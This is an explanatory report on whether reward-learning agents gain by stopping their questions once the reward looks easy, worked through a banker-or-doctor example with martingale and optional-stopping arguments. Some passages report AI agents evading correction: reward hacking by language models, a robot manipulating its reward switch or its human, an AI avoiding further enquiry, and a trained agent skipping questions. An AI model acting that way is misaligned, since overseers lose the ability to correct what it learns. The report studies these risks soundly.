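# Can a reward-learning agent profit by stopping its questions once its reward looks easy?

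## How an agent learns its reward by asking, and the worry about when it stops

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent tries out actions and adjusts its behaviour to score higher. The reward function sets the score, and in the classical setting a programmer writes it before training begins. In reward learning, the agent starts out unsure which of several candidate reward functions it should maximise, and it learns this from people, who answer its questions, compare samples of its behaviour or correct its mistakes. Some agents learn the reward while they work. They act on their current estimate of it and decide when that estimate is good enough to stop asking.

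Some candidate reward functions can be much easier to satisfy than others. If the answers so far point to an easy one, the agent seems to have a reason to stop asking before another answer points to a harder one. This worry applies even if every answer is honest and the agent's estimate is unbiased, meaning that it errs in neither direction on average.

### Why designers let agents learn rewards from people

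In a game, the reward function is nearly obvious. Winning earns positive reward and losing earns negative reward, according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Engineers can also build rewards from things they can measure, such as energy use or collisions, but much of what people want from a machine can't be measured this way. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) gave the example of a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg. A programmer would have to define the reward in terms of the robot's sensor readings, and it is not clear how to express "clean" or "properly scrambled" that way. A rough substitute is easy to write, but the robot may then score well on it without doing what anyone wanted, which researchers call reward hacking. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) found that leading language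 models still do this, scoring high on the reward they could observe but poorly on safety objectives that the tests kept hidden.

People can often recognise good behaviour that they cannot define or demonstrate, and reward learning makes use of this. Christiano and colleagues showed people pairs of one- to two-second video clips from Atari games and simulated robots, and asked which clip they preferred. Their algorithm fitted a reward function to these choices. Meanwhile, the agent trained on the function's current predictions, and people compared new clips of its latest behaviour. They gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment. They also made mistakes, so the fitting procedure assumed a 10% chance that a person answered at random.

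The method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is now a routine stage in training chatbots. In the basic recipe described in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), engineers first train a language model that can follow questions, then collect human preferences and train a reward model on them, and finally optimise the language model against that reward model. A language model trained this way does not choose how many questions people answer, so it cannot profit by stopping them early.

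Other designs leave the choice to the agent. The robot in *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) uses a diagnosis of which parts of the reward its human teacher left underspecified to ask its own questions about them. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) studies an agent that can search for missing information before it turns to a human. In one example, the agent asks immediately if a question costs 1.5 or less, but asks only after six failed searches if a question costs 60.

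Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, built an assistant that is closer still to the agent this report is about. It keeps a set of weighted guesses about what the user wants and revises the weights during the conversation. Before asking a question, it simulates the possible answers and estimates how well it could act on them. It asks only if that value, minus a penalty for bothering the user, exceeds the value of acting at once. On a household planning benchmark, this assistant reached preference satisfaction rates of 56–59%, against 44% for a model fine-tuned to ask clarifying questions, and it asked roughly a fifth as many questions. Good stopping decisions therefore save people trouble. But the assistant bases these decisions on its own estimate of the reward, because it has no access to the true one.

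### Histories, policies, queries and posteriors

A small amount of notation makes the suspicion precise. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, describe an agent that takes an action a₁ and receives an observation o₁, takes a₂ and receives o₂, and so on. The record up to step n is a history:

hₙ = a₁o₁a₂o₂ … aₙoₙ

A policy is the agent's rule for choosing its next action, given the history so far. A reward function R assigns a single number, R(hₙ), to each complete history hₙ. A query is an action whose observation is a person's answer.

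A reward-learning process is a rule that maps what the agent has done and seen, hₙ, to probabilities over the candidate reward functions, P(R | hₙ). The agent's posterior is its probabilities given the answers so far. A stopping rule is the part of the policy that determines, from those answers, whether the agent asks again or acts.

The problem comes from these definitions, because they make the probabilities depend on the history, which includes the agent's own actions. An agent that stops after one question has a different history from one that asks ten, so it may end up with a different view of its task.

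### A child choosing between banking and medicine

Armstrong and colleagues illustrate their definitions with a child who asks a parent for career advice. One possible reward function rewards becoming a banker, and the other rewards becoming a doctor. Banking is much easier to do well at, so the banker reward function gives 10 and the doctor reward function gives 1. A parent always gives a definitive answer, and a single answer settles the question permanently.

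A child who gets a definitive answer has no reason to ask again, so the question of when to stop arises only if the parents are less reliable. Suppose each answer is right only 80% of the time, whichever career is the right one, and errors are independent, as if the child asked a different relative each time. The child may ask as often as it likes, and for now there is no penalty for asking. When it stops, it picks one career. The banker reward is the easy one and the doctor reward is the hard one. Choosing the wrong career earns no reward.

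| | Banker is the right reward | Doctor is the right reward |
|---|---|---|
| The child goes into banking | 10 | 0 |
| The child goes into medicine | 0 | 1 |

Write b for the child's probability that the easy reward is the right one. Before any answers, b = 0.5.

Now the child asks once and hears "easy". Bayes' rule gives the new probability. It takes the chance that the easy reward is right and the answer is "easy", and divides it by the total chance of hearing "easy":

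b = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8

It may help to picture a hundred such children. Fifty of them should become bankers, and 40 of these hear "easy". The other fifty should become doctors, but 10 of them hear "easy" as well, by mistake. So 50 children hear "easy", and for 40 of the 50 it is true. If the answer is "hard", the same calculation runs the other way:

b = (0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2

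Because the two kinds of answer are equally reliable, an "easy" and a "hard" cancel out. A child that hears "hard" and then "easy" is back at 0.5, and another "easy" takes it to 0.8.

### The worry

A child that cares about its expected reward would rather hear "easy" than "hard". At b = 0.5, it expects 10 × 0.5 = 5 from going into banking. After hearing "easy", it expects 8. After hearing "hard", it expects 2 from banking and 0.8 from medicine, both less than the 5 it expected before asking.

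The agent can choose when to stop asking, though not what answers it gets. Suppose it stops and collects its reward if it hears "easy". If it hears "hard", it treats the question as unsettled and asks again, hoping that later answers will bring b back up.

This does change how often the child reaches its favourite estimate. With a single question, b ends at 0.8 in half of all cases. If the child can instead ask up to three questions and stops as soon as b reaches 0.8, it gets there when the first answer is "easy" or when the answers run "hard", "easy", "easy". The chance of this is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.928 when the easy reward is the right one, and 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.232 when the hard reward is. The two cases are equally likely, so the child finishes at 0.8 in 58% of cases, up from 50%. Among children who should become doctors, the share who end up 80% sure of banking rises from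 20% to 23.2%. These figures don't show that the child has gained anything, because they leave out where b ends in the other 42% of cases, but they do show why the manoeuvre looks profitable.

The manoeuvre is also much subtler than the tampering that people usually fear from reward-learning agents. The blog post *rigged reward learning* describes a hypothetical domestic robot with a switch that tells it whether to tidy or to cook. Cooking earns more reward, so the robot sets the switch itself or manipulates the human who was supposed to set it. The child, by contrast, asks fair questions and takes every answer into account, and chooses only when to stop asking.

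A post that accompanied the 2020 paper *Learning and manipulating learning* gives an example closer to the child's situation. An AI has to find out whether humans prefer cake or death, and it can consult two guards, one of whom always lies. It is told to work out which guard is truthful and, once it is sure, to take that guard's answer as the truth. Suppose the AI is nearly sure that the red guard is honest and that he will probably say "cake", but death would be far easier to deliver. Becoming fully sure would commit the AI to cake, so it could instead leave and, in the post's words, "never enquire further".

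Armstrong and colleagues trained a simulated agent that behaves much like this. It moves around a small grid with money to the north, a stethoscope to the south and a parent on either side, and it loses 0.1 per turn. In one version, both parents are certain to say "doctor", but the learning process keeps the agent's reward at an even mixture of banker and doctor until the agent asks one of them. The trained agent asks nobody and goes straight to the money. This earns ½ × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9 under the mixed reward, but −0.1 under the doctor reward, which is the correct one here. Walking to the stethoscope would have earned 0.9 under the doctor reward.

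So an agent can gain, by its own reckoning, from not asking. The simulated agent had an advantage that the child lacks. The answers it would get were certain in advance, but its estimate did not include them until it asked. The child knows nothing about what its next relative will say beyond what it can infer from b. The grid experiment does not settle whether the child can gain without that advantage.

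### The researcher who stops at significance

Optional stopping in scientific research looks very similar. A researcher who tests for an effect usually computes a p-value, the probability of data at least as extreme as those observed if there were no effect, and by convention calls the result significant if the p-value is below 0.05. With optional stopping, the researcher checks the p-value after each batch of participants, stops if the result is significant and otherwise recruits more. In *Big little lies*, Stefan and Schönbrodt (2023) list this among twelve ways of making a non-significant result significant, and they cite a survey in which 15.6% of researchers admitted to it. They also simulated it on data with no real effect, where a sound procedure would give a false positive 5% of the time. False positives became more common the more often the simulated researcher checked, and were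 especially common with a check after every participant. The paper notes that a researcher with unlimited resources would be certain to get a significant result eventually.

If the same held for the child, the worry would be well founded, because the child could keep asking until b looked right, whatever the truth. But according to *Is N-Hacking Ever OK?*, even scientists' false alarms increase only modestly if they add data only when the p-value is already close to the threshold. More importantly, the child keeps a posterior instead of computing a p-value, so it is more like a researcher who uses Bayesian statistics. Such a researcher may stop on a Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predicted the data. By convention, a factor above 3 counts as moderate evidence. One "easy" answer gives the child a factor of 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, so by that standard it could stop after a single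 question. Sadibolova and Terhune (2025), in *Experimenter evidence unmasking as a confound in optional stopping*, report that Bayesian stopping is becoming more common, partly because many researchers think it is robust against inflated false alarms, but that statistical criticism of it continues.

### What the answer depends on

Whether the child, or any agent like it, profits from stopping at the right moment depends on how the answers change the estimate of the reward, whose estimate determines the score, and who acts on that estimate.

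The child updates b by Bayes' rule, using the correct reliability for its relatives. The agent on the grid followed a different rule, and its estimate didn't change until it asked, even when it could fully predict the answer. Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process riggable if the agent's policy can shift the expected final estimate, and uninfluenceable if the process only uncovers a fact the agent cannot change.

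The child's nominal value is its score under its own final estimate, and its true value is its score under the reward function it was meant to learn. A child that stops at b = 0.8 and goes into banking has a nominal value of 8. Its true value is 10 if banking was right and 0 otherwise.

The child also acts on its own estimate. It stops asking, takes the job and lives with the result. Many agents instead report to someone else. If a parent pays for whichever training the child's estimate favours, and the child just wants to go to banking school, then the child needs an estimate that persuades the parent and may care very little whether banking is the right career.

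## Why stopping early cannot shift the average estimate

A child that stops asking as soon as it is 80% sure of banking reaches that estimate more often than a child that asks only once. But the rule also leaves some children with lower estimates than a single question could give them, and the two effects cancel exactly. The final value of b, averaged over all possible answers, equals its starting value whatever stopping rule the child uses.

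### One more question leaves the average unchanged

Take a child at any value of b that is about to ask a question. It will hear "easy" with probability m, where

m = 0.8b + 0.2(1 − b)

The first term covers the case where the easy reward is right and the relative is correct, and the second covers the case where the hard reward is right and the relative is mistaken. Bayes' rule moves the child to 0.8b / m if it hears "easy" and to 0.2b / (1 − m) if it hears "hard". To find the average, weight each new estimate by the chance of the answer that leads to it:

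m × 0.8b / m + (1 − m) × 0.2b / (1 − m) = 0.8b + 0.2b = b

The chance of each answer appears once as a weight and once as a divisor, so it drops out. This leaves b times the sum of the two answers' chances if the easy reward is right. Those chances add up to 1, so the average is b. This result doesn't depend on the 80% figure, and it would be the same for a less reliable relative, a question with ten possible answers, or a child that picks its next question based on the last answer.

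Mathematicians call b a martingale because its expected next value always equals its present value. For a child at b = 0.2, the chance of hearing "easy" is 0.32, which would raise b to 0.5. The chance of hearing "hard" is 0.68, which would lower b to 1/17. The expected next value is 0.32 × 0.5 + 0.68 × 1/17 = 0.16 + 0.04 = 0.2.

The cancellation works only if the agent updates with the same probabilities it uses to predict the answers. The agent that Armstrong and colleagues trained on a grid didn't do this, because its estimate left out an answer it could fully predict.

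The average also covers both possibilities about which career is right. One question raises the average estimate from 0.5 to 0.68 among children who should become bankers and lowers it to 0.32 among those who should become doctors. A child can't exploit this because it doesn't know which group it belongs to.

### Stopping after a first "easy"

Suppose the child stops if the first answer is "easy", and otherwise asks once more. Half of all children hear "easy" first. The other half drop to b = 0.2, where the chance of hearing "easy" next is 0.32, as above. So a child hears "hard" and then "easy" with probability 0.5 × 0.32 = 0.16, and "hard" twice with probability 0.5 × 0.68 = 0.34.

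| Answers | Chance | Final b | Chance × final b |
|---|---|---|---|
| easy | 0.50 | 0.8 | 0.40 |
| hard, easy | 0.16 | 0.5 | 0.08 |
| hard, hard | 0.34 | 1/17 | 0.02 |
| **All** | **1.00** | | **0.50** |

Out of every 100 children, the second question brings 16 who first heard "hard" back up to 0.5. But it lowers the other 34 who first heard "hard" to 1/17, or about 0.06, which is much lower than any child would be after a single question.

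In the version with up to three questions, 58% of children finish at 0.8, 16% finish at 0.2, and the remaining 26% hear "hard" three times and finish at 1/65. The average is 0.464 + 0.032 + 0.004, which is again 0.5.

### The optional stopping theorem

Checking rules one at a time can't rule out some cleverer rule, perhaps one with no limit on the number of questions. The general result is the optional stopping theorem, which some textbooks name after the probabilist Joseph Doob. Let M₀, M₁, M₂, … be a martingale, and let T be the step at which a stopping rule ends it. The rule may use everything observed so far but nothing that comes later. "Stop just before the first 'hard' answer" therefore doesn't count as a stopping rule, because the child would have to know the next answer. The expected value of M at step T equals M₀ if at least one of these conditions holds:

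- The rule always stops within some fixed number of steps.
- The expected number of steps is finite, and the expected size of the next step never exceeds some fixed limit.
- M stays between two fixed limits until the rule stops it.

A posterior always meets the last condition because a probability lies between 0 and 1. The theorem therefore applies even to a child that might never stop asking questions. A bounded martingale converges to a limit, and the theorem uses that limit as the child's final estimate.

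There is also a more direct way to see the result. Let θ be 1 if the easy reward is right and 0 if the hard one is. The child doesn't know θ, but nothing it asks can change it, and b is simply the child's expected value of θ given the answers so far. Averaging those expectations over all the histories at which the child might stop gives back the expected value of θ itself:

E[b at T] = E[ E[θ | answers up to T] ] = E[θ] = 0.5

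Suppose a hundred children follow the two-question rule. Of the 50 who stop at 0.8, 40 should become bankers, along with 8 of the 16 who stop at 0.5 and 2 of the 34 who stop at 1/17. The total is 50, the same as at the start. A different stopping rule would group the children differently, but it can't change how many of them should become bankers.

The theorem's conditions matter because without them a stopping rule can shift the average. Suppose a gambler wins 1 on heads, loses 1 on tails, and quits as soon as he is ahead by 1. His total is a martingale that starts at 0, but with unlimited time and credit he is certain to finish at +1. A formula in lecture notes by Zhou (2023) shows how a limit on his losses changes this. If he must also quit when he is down by 99, he ends there with probability 1/100, and the game lasts 99 flips on average. On average, 99 wins of 1 offset each loss of 99,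 so his expected final total is 0. If the limit is a loss of 999, the chance of ending there falls to 1/1,000 and the average game lasts 999 flips. With no limit, he never has to take the loss, but the expected length of the game is infinite and his total can fall without bound before he finishes, so none of the theorem's three conditions holds.

The answers the child receives form a similar walk. If each "easy" adds 1 to a count and each "hard" subtracts 1, b depends only on the count and reaches 0.8 when the count reaches +1. The count has no lower limit either, but the child can't rely on eventually reaching +1 as the gambler can, because the relatives' answers are informative. If the hard reward is right, each answer lowers the count with probability 0.8, so a count that has fallen below zero will probably fall further. The count would behave like the gambler's total only if the relatives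 answered by flipping coins, and then their answers would carry no information and b would stay at 0.5 whatever the count was.

### How far luck can carry the child

The gambler can go into unlimited debt while he waits to win, but a child that starts at probability p can lose at most p, which limits how often it can win.

Suppose the child stops as soon as its posterior reaches some target q, and let r be the chance that it ever gets there. In those cases it finishes at q or above. In all the others it finishes at 0 or above. Since the average has to be p,

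p ≥ r × q + (1 − r) × 0, so r ≤ p / q

The chance of ever reaching 0.8 from 0.5 is therefore at most 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625, no matter how many questions the child asks.

In this example the chance is exactly 0.625. If the easy reward is right, the count drifts upwards and is certain to reach +1 eventually. If the hard reward is right, let u be the chance that the count ever climbs one step above its present level. Either the next answer is "easy", with probability 0.2, or it is "hard" and the count then has two steps to climb:

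u = 0.2 + 0.8u²

This equation has two solutions, 1 and 0.25. If u were 1, every child would reach 0.8, which the bound rules out, so u = 0.25. The overall chance of reaching 0.8 is therefore 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.625. The remaining 37.5% of children all should become doctors. They keep asking forever while their posterior sinks towards 0, so the average posterior is 0.625 × 0.8 + 0.375 × 0 = 0.5.

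Asking more questions helps the child surprisingly little. The child gets b to 0.8 in 50% of cases with one question, 58% with up to three, 60.6% with up to five and 62.5% with no limit. The extra 12.5 percentage points could still matter if the parent will pay for banking school once b reaches 0.8.

More ambitious targets are harder to reach by luck. *Optional Stopping with Bayes Factors* (Hendriksen, de Heide and Grünwald, 2020) proves that if each hypothesis assigns definite probabilities to the data, the chance that the Bayes factor in favour of the false one ever reaches 1/α is at most α. A researcher who relies on p-values has no such limit. A child that starts at 0.5 needs a Bayes factor of 99 to be 99% sure of banking, so at most 1 in 99 of the children who should become doctors can ever become that sure. In the example, it takes four more "easy" answers than "hard" ones, and the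 chance of that for these children is 0.25⁴, or 1 in 256.

### Reasoning to a foregone conclusion

Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld (1996), in *Reasoning to a Foregone Conclusion*, asked when a Bayesian could design an experiment certain to raise the probability of a chosen hypothesis. This is impossible with ordinary probabilities, because the possible final estimates average out to the prior and so can't all lie above it.

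The impossibility depends on an assumption called countable additivity: for an infinite list of outcomes that can't overlap, the probability that one of them occurs is the sum of their probabilities. Some Bayesians require this only of finite lists. Kadane and colleagues showed that such a Bayesian may be able to design an experiment with a foregone conclusion.

A small invented case shows how this can happen. Suppose someone is about to show the child a positive whole number. If the easy reward is right, the number is 1 with probability 1/2, 2 with probability 1/4, 3 with probability 1/8, and so on. If the hard reward is right, every positive whole number is equally likely. There are infinitely many of them, so each one has probability 0, although one of them is sure to appear. Whatever number n the child sees, Bayes' rule gives

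b = (0.5 × 1/2ⁿ) / (0.5 × 1/2ⁿ + 0.5 × 0) = 1

The child starts with a probability of 0.5 for banking and knows that looking will make it certain of banking, even if it should become a doctor. According to Kadane and colleagues, an agent with probabilities like these might rationally pay not to see the result of a free experiment.

An even spread over all whole numbers is an improper prior, meaning its weights add up to infinity instead of 1. Statisticians commonly use improper priors, often to express ignorance about a quantity with no upper limit. The protection can fail for these priors in the same way. It holds for the child in the running example, who has two candidate rewards, two possible answers to each question, and ordinary probabilities for all of them. A designer who gives an agent a flat prior over infinitely many candidate reward functions would have to check whether the protection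 still holds.

### Whether 80% still means 80%

Even if selective stopping can't change the average estimate, it might seem to make individual estimates less reliable. If a child could have stopped at several points and chose the one where it was 80% sure of banking, its estimate seems less trustworthy than that of a child that asked once and happened to hear "easy".

When a calibrated child reports 80% for banking, banking is right 80% of the time. The rule with up to three questions raises the share of future doctors who finish at 0.8 from 20% to 23.2%, but it also raises the share of future bankers who do from 80% to 92.8%. Since 92.8 / 23.2 = 4, bankers still outnumber doctors by four to one among children who finish at 0.8.

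Psychologists have argued about this point as it applies to experiments. Edwards, Lindman and Savage wrote in 1963 that Bayesians may collect data "until a point has been proven or disproven". Fifty years later, two groups challenged this view with computer simulations in which optional stopping changed how often large Bayes factors appeared. One group, Sanborn and Hills, concluded that the choice of stopping rule could greatly increase an experimenter's chance of finding the evidence they wanted.

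Rouder (2014), in *Optional stopping*, replied that they had measured the wrong thing. He simulated 20,000 experiments with no effect and 20,000 with an effect of a fixed size, and computed the posterior odds for each. Then he took the experiments with roughly the same odds and counted how many came from each group. Of those with odds of about 3.5 to 1 against an effect, 3,072 came from the group without an effect and 858 from the group with one, a ratio of 3.6 to 1.

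Those experiments had ten observations each. Rouder then let each experiment run until the odds reached 10 to 1 in either direction, or until it had 25 observations. About 58% of the experiments reached 10 to 1, so the results formed large clumps at the two stopping points. The computed odds still matched the actual ratios, apart from small differences due to chance. They also matched when the simulated researcher stopped as soon as the p-value fell below 0.05. Under that rule, though, about 11.5% of the experiments without an effect had significant p-values, instead of the intended 5%.

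The critics were right that a researcher can make a given result more common by choosing when to stop, just as the child raises its chance of reaching 0.8. Rouder argued that the result still means the same thing when it appears.

Hendriksen and colleagues give a short proof. Every history at which the agent might stop with a Bayes factor of c is, by definition, c times as likely under one hypothesis as under the other. The total probability of any collection of such histories is therefore also c times as large under the first hypothesis as under the second. The stopping rule determines which histories belong to the collection, but it can't change the ratio. For example, a child with up to three questions can stop at 0.8 after "easy", which has probability 0.8 or 0.2 depending on which reward is right, or after "hard, easy, easy", which has probability 0.128 or 0.032. Both ratios are 4, so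 the ratio of the sums is 4.

This is also why the child doesn't need to correct its estimate for how it decided to stop. Its stopping rule depends only on the answers so far, not on which career is right. As Bayarri, Benjamin and colleagues (2015) explain in *Rejection Odds and Rejection Ratios*, the stopping rule multiplies the probability of the data by the same constant under both hypotheses, and the constant cancels when the two probabilities are compared. A child that has heard "hard, easy" should have an estimate of 0.5 whether it had planned to ask two questions or would have stopped after one if the first answer had been different.

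*Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians* (de Heide and Grünwald, 2017) repeats and varies Rouder's simulations to show the limits of his result. Rouder drew the truth for each simulated experiment from the same prior that the simulated researcher used. The odds are therefore calibrated on average over that prior, which is reassuring only to someone who believes the prior. Many researchers instead use a default prior, chosen for convenience or by convention. De Heide and Grünwald tested a stricter standard, under which the odds must stay calibrated at each value of an unknown quantity, such as the spread of the data. Most default priors failed it under optional stopping. Some default priors even depend on the sampling plan, so the same data give different odds under different stopping rules. The journal version has a milder title, *Why optional stopping can be a problem for Bayesians*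 (2020).

Nobody can draw a simulated truth from an improper prior, because its weights add up to infinity. Hendriksen and colleagues prove that a version of calibration still holds for such priors, but only if the researcher doesn't stop before collecting enough data to turn the prior into an ordinary probability distribution.

For the child to meet the standard, half of all children must be suited to banking, and relatives must be right 80% of the time. If either figure is wrong, a child who is 80% sure may not be right 80% of the time.

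### The same average can earn different rewards

The theorem fixes the average estimate, but the child wants reward, which it earns by choosing a career. A child that asks nothing finishes at b = 0.5. A child that learns the truth for certain finishes at 1 half the time and at 0 half the time, so its average is also 0.5. The first child goes into banking and expects a reward of 0.5 × 10 = 5. The second uses what it learned to choose the right career, so it expects 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1 = 5.5.

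## What the agent gains or loses by its own estimate when it stops

Whether the child gains by stopping at a favourable moment depends on how much reward the child can expect at each estimate where it might stop.

### The value of acting now

Banking has an expected reward of 10b, and medicine has one of 1 − b. A child that stops takes the better of the two, so the value of acting now is

V(b) = max(10b, 1 − b)

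The two careers are equally good at b = 1/11, or about 0.09, so the child goes into medicine only if it is more than 91% sure that the hard reward is correct.

The graph of V consists of two straight lines. It falls from 1 at b = 0 to 10/11 at b = 1/11, then rises to 10 at b = 1. V is convex, which means that a straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. V would still be convex with more careers, because each career would add another straight line and V would equal the highest line at each value of b.

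### Why a free question never lowers expected reward

Jensen's inequality is a general fact about convex functions: the average of the function's values is at least as large as its value at the average. Suppose again that the child hears "easy" with probability m. Then

m × V(b after "easy") + (1 − m) × V(b after "hard") ≥ V(b)

The left side is what the child expects if it asks one free question and then acts, and the right side is what it expects if it acts now. V(b) appears on the right because b doesn't change on average when the child asks. The left side minus the right is the value of the question, which is never negative.

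This also follows without convexity. The child could ask the question, ignore the answer and go into banking anyway, which would earn as much as not asking. Picking the better career after each answer would earn at least that much.

The value of a question is zero if no answer would change the child's choice. At b = 0.5, for example, one question moves the child to 0.8 or 0.2, and it goes into banking in both cases. It expects 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 2 = 5, the same as before. At b = 0.2, another "hard" answer would lower b to 1/17 and send the child into medicine, so a question there is worth something:

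0.32 × 5 + 0.68 × 16/17 = 1.6 + 0.64 = 2.24

Acting at once would earn 2, so the question is worth 0.24.

The child also gains nothing, by its own estimate, from stopping while that estimate looks good. At b = 0.8, it expects a reward of 8. A "hard" answer would cut this to 5, but there is a 68% chance of hearing "easy", which would raise it to about 9.41. The expected reward after asking is therefore 0.68 × 9.41 + 0.32 × 5 = 8, the same as if it stopped. By stopping, the child avoids possible bad news but also gives up possible good news, and neither would change what it does.

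I. J. Good published the general theorem in 1967, for any finite number of possible answers and actions. According to Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, Frank Ramsey had anticipated it in an unpublished note and Janina Hosiasson in a neglected 1931 article. According to Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, the theorem assumes that the agent maximises expected utility and is certain that it will update by Bayes' rule. It also assumes that learning is free, meaning that learning changes the agent's probabilities but not its available actions or how much it values their results. A question that changes what people want, for example, is not free in this sense.

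In the early 1950s, David Blackwell proved a related theorem that compares sources of information. One source is at least as useful as another for every possible decision if and only if someone could imitate the other by adding noise to the first. For example, a relative who is right 80% of the time, heard over a bad telephone line that reverses one answer in six, gives answers as reliable as those of a relative who is right 70% of the time. The child should therefore never prefer the 70% relative, whatever the rewards of the two careers. QuantEcon's *Blackwell’s Theorem on Comparing Experiments* explains that when there are only two possibilities, the more informative source spreads the posterior more widely around the same average. One answer from the 70% relative moves b from 0.5 to 0.7 or 0.3, while one from the 80% relative moves it to 0.8 or 0.2.

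A child that stops early gets less information than one that follows the same rule but then keeps asking. So if asking is free, stopping early never earns more than continuing, whatever the payoffs.

### What different plans earn

The table compares several plans for a child that starts at b = 0.5 and can ask for free.

| Plan | Expected reward | Average number of questions |
|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 5 | 0 |
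| Always ask once | 5 | 1 |
| Always ask twice | 5.12 | 2 |
| Stop after a first "easy", otherwise ask twice | 5.12 | 1.5 |
| Always ask three times | 5.216 | 3 |
| Ask up to three times, but stop at b = 0.8 | 5.216 | 2 |
| Ask without limit until b reaches 0.8 | 5.375 | no finite average |
| Learn the truth | 5.5 | – |

A child that always asks twice hears "easy" both times with probability 0.34, which raises b to 16/17. It hears one answer of each kind with probability 0.32 and "hard" twice with probability 0.34. Its expected reward is 0.34 × 160/17 + 0.32 × 5 + 0.34 × 16/17 = 3.2 + 1.6 + 0.32 = 5.12.

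A child that stops after a first "easy" expects 0.5 × 8 + 0.16 × 5 + 0.34 × 16/17 = 4 + 0.8 + 0.32, which is also 5.12. It loses nothing by skipping the second question, because after one "easy" a single further answer can't bring b below 0.5, so the child would go into banking regardless. It saves half a question on average. The plans with up to three questions match for the same reason, since a child at 0.8 with two questions left can't fall below 0.2.

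The plan with no limit looks most like the manoeuvre that started the worry, and it does earn more than never asking. But the children who reach their target aren't the source of the gain. They make up 62.5% of the total and expect 8 each, which contributes 0.625 × 8 = 5 to the average, exactly what all the children would have earned together without asking. The extra 0.375 comes from the other 37.5%, who learn that they should become doctors. (They never stop asking, so 5.375 is what the plan approaches if the child must choose after some very large number of questions.)

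A policy of stopping for good at 0.8 earns the child 0.125 less on average than learning the truth. A fifth of the children who stop there, or 12.5% of all children, should have become doctors, and each of them would have earned 1 instead of 0 by asking for longer.

### When questions cost something

Stopping early becomes beneficial when each question carries a penalty. If the penalty is 0.05, a child that always asks twice nets 5.12 − 0.10 = 5.02. A child that stops after a first "easy" asks 1.5 questions on average, so it nets 5.12 − 0.075 = 5.045. Its gain of 0.025 is the average penalty it avoids by skipping questions it didn't need.

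The effect of costs is easier to see with a question that settles the matter. Suppose the child can pay 0.3 to learn for certain which reward is right. It then expects 10b + (1 − b), minus the 0.3. If it is leaning towards banking, acting now would earn 10b, so the answer is worth 1 − b. It pays for the answer only if

1 − b > 0.3, or b < 0.7

If it is leaning towards medicine, acting now would earn 1 − b, and the answer is worth 10b. It pays only if

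10b > 0.3, or b > 0.03

The child stops asking once it is 70% sure of the easy reward, but has to be 97% sure of the hard one. If two children have each had one free answer that is 80% reliable, their evidence is equally strong, but only the one who heard the less convenient answer, "hard", asks again. The child who heard "easy" puts the probability of the easy reward at 0.8. It stops because acting now earns 8, while asking for certainty would earn 8.2 − 0.3 = 7.9 after the deduction for asking. The child who heard "hard" puts the same probability at 0.2, and asks because that raises its expected reward from 2 to 2.5.

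The child is only weighing what it loses by asking against the mistakes a question might prevent, although an onlooker could easily take this for manipulation. It misses a reward of 1 if it wrongly becomes a banker and a reward of 10 if it wrongly becomes a doctor, so it makes sense to be more careful about the second mistake. If both careers gave a reward of 1, the thresholds would be 0.7 and 0.3, and the child would be equally careful about both mistakes.

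In general, if the easy reward yields E, the hard reward yields D and reaching certainty reduces the child's reward by c, the child stops when b is above 1 − c/D or below c/E. (If c is so large that these limits cross, it never asks.) The upper threshold doesn't depend on E, so raising the banker's reward from 10 to 100 would leave it at 0.7 and lower the other threshold from 0.03 to 0.003. An easier reward therefore makes the child more reluctant to accept "medicine", but doesn't make it accept "banking" on weaker evidence.

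Whether this lopsidedness is a fault depends on where the numbers came from. If being a good banker matters ten times as much as being a good doctor, the child is asking the right number of questions. But the banker reward may be 10 only because points are easy to earn in banking, and the parents would mind either mistake equally. The child then asks too few questions when it leans towards banking, or too many when it leans towards medicine, depending on which number is wrong. The relatives can't correct this, since they tell the child which career is right and not how much it matters. Watching a child that already knew its reward function wouldn't reveal the problem either, because multiplying a reward function by ten changes how an uncertain child weighs it against another, but not which career is best under it.

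### Two published rules for when to stop

Researchers have proposed some stopping rules based on expected gain in reward and others based on expected gain in information. The two kinds of rule can treat an easy reward very differently.

In *Selecting Operator Queries using Expected Myopic Gain*, Cohn, Maxim and colleagues consider a machine, such as a robotic vehicle, that may be unsure how its surroundings work or what its human operator values, and can ask the operator for help. It estimates how much the answer to each possible question would improve its later decisions, and asks the best question only if the expected gain exceeds the cost of asking.

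Cohn and colleagues define the gain from an answer by comparing the machine's new plan with its old one, using the updated probabilities for both. Simply subtracting its expected reward before the answer from its expected reward afterwards would make bad news look like a loss. For example, a child at b = 0.2 expects a reward of 2, but only 0.94 after hearing "hard". If it had stuck with banking, it could now expect only 10/17, or 0.59, so the answer has improved its prospects by 0.35. It has a 68% chance of hearing "hard", and an "easy" answer wouldn't change its plan, so the expected gain is 0.68 × 0.35 = 0.24, the same value of a question as before.

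The rule was tested in two small simulated worlds. When the machine asked about rewards in a grid of nine squares, the question it chose was worth 1.23 on average. A random question was worth 0.85, and the best single question chosen with hindsight was worth 1.34.

A "myopic" machine looks only one question ahead. The paper proves that the myopic rule is optimal if the machine can ask just one question and never changes its plan after the answer. It notes that the rule can go wrong otherwise, because it ignores how one question may lead to a better one. For the child at b = 0.5, no single answer can change its choice, so the rule values the first question at zero, and the child stops immediately if questions have any positive cost. Yet two free questions together are worth 0.12. The shortsighted child therefore stops too soon, while leaning towards the easy reward, even though it has no preference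 for ignorance.

When Cohn and colleagues let their machine ask a series of questions, each one generally added less than the last, so eventually further questions weren't worth asking. Looking only one step ahead is fairly safe when gains shrink this way. The child's questions don't follow this pattern, because the first adds nothing, the second adds 0.12 and the third adds 0.096.

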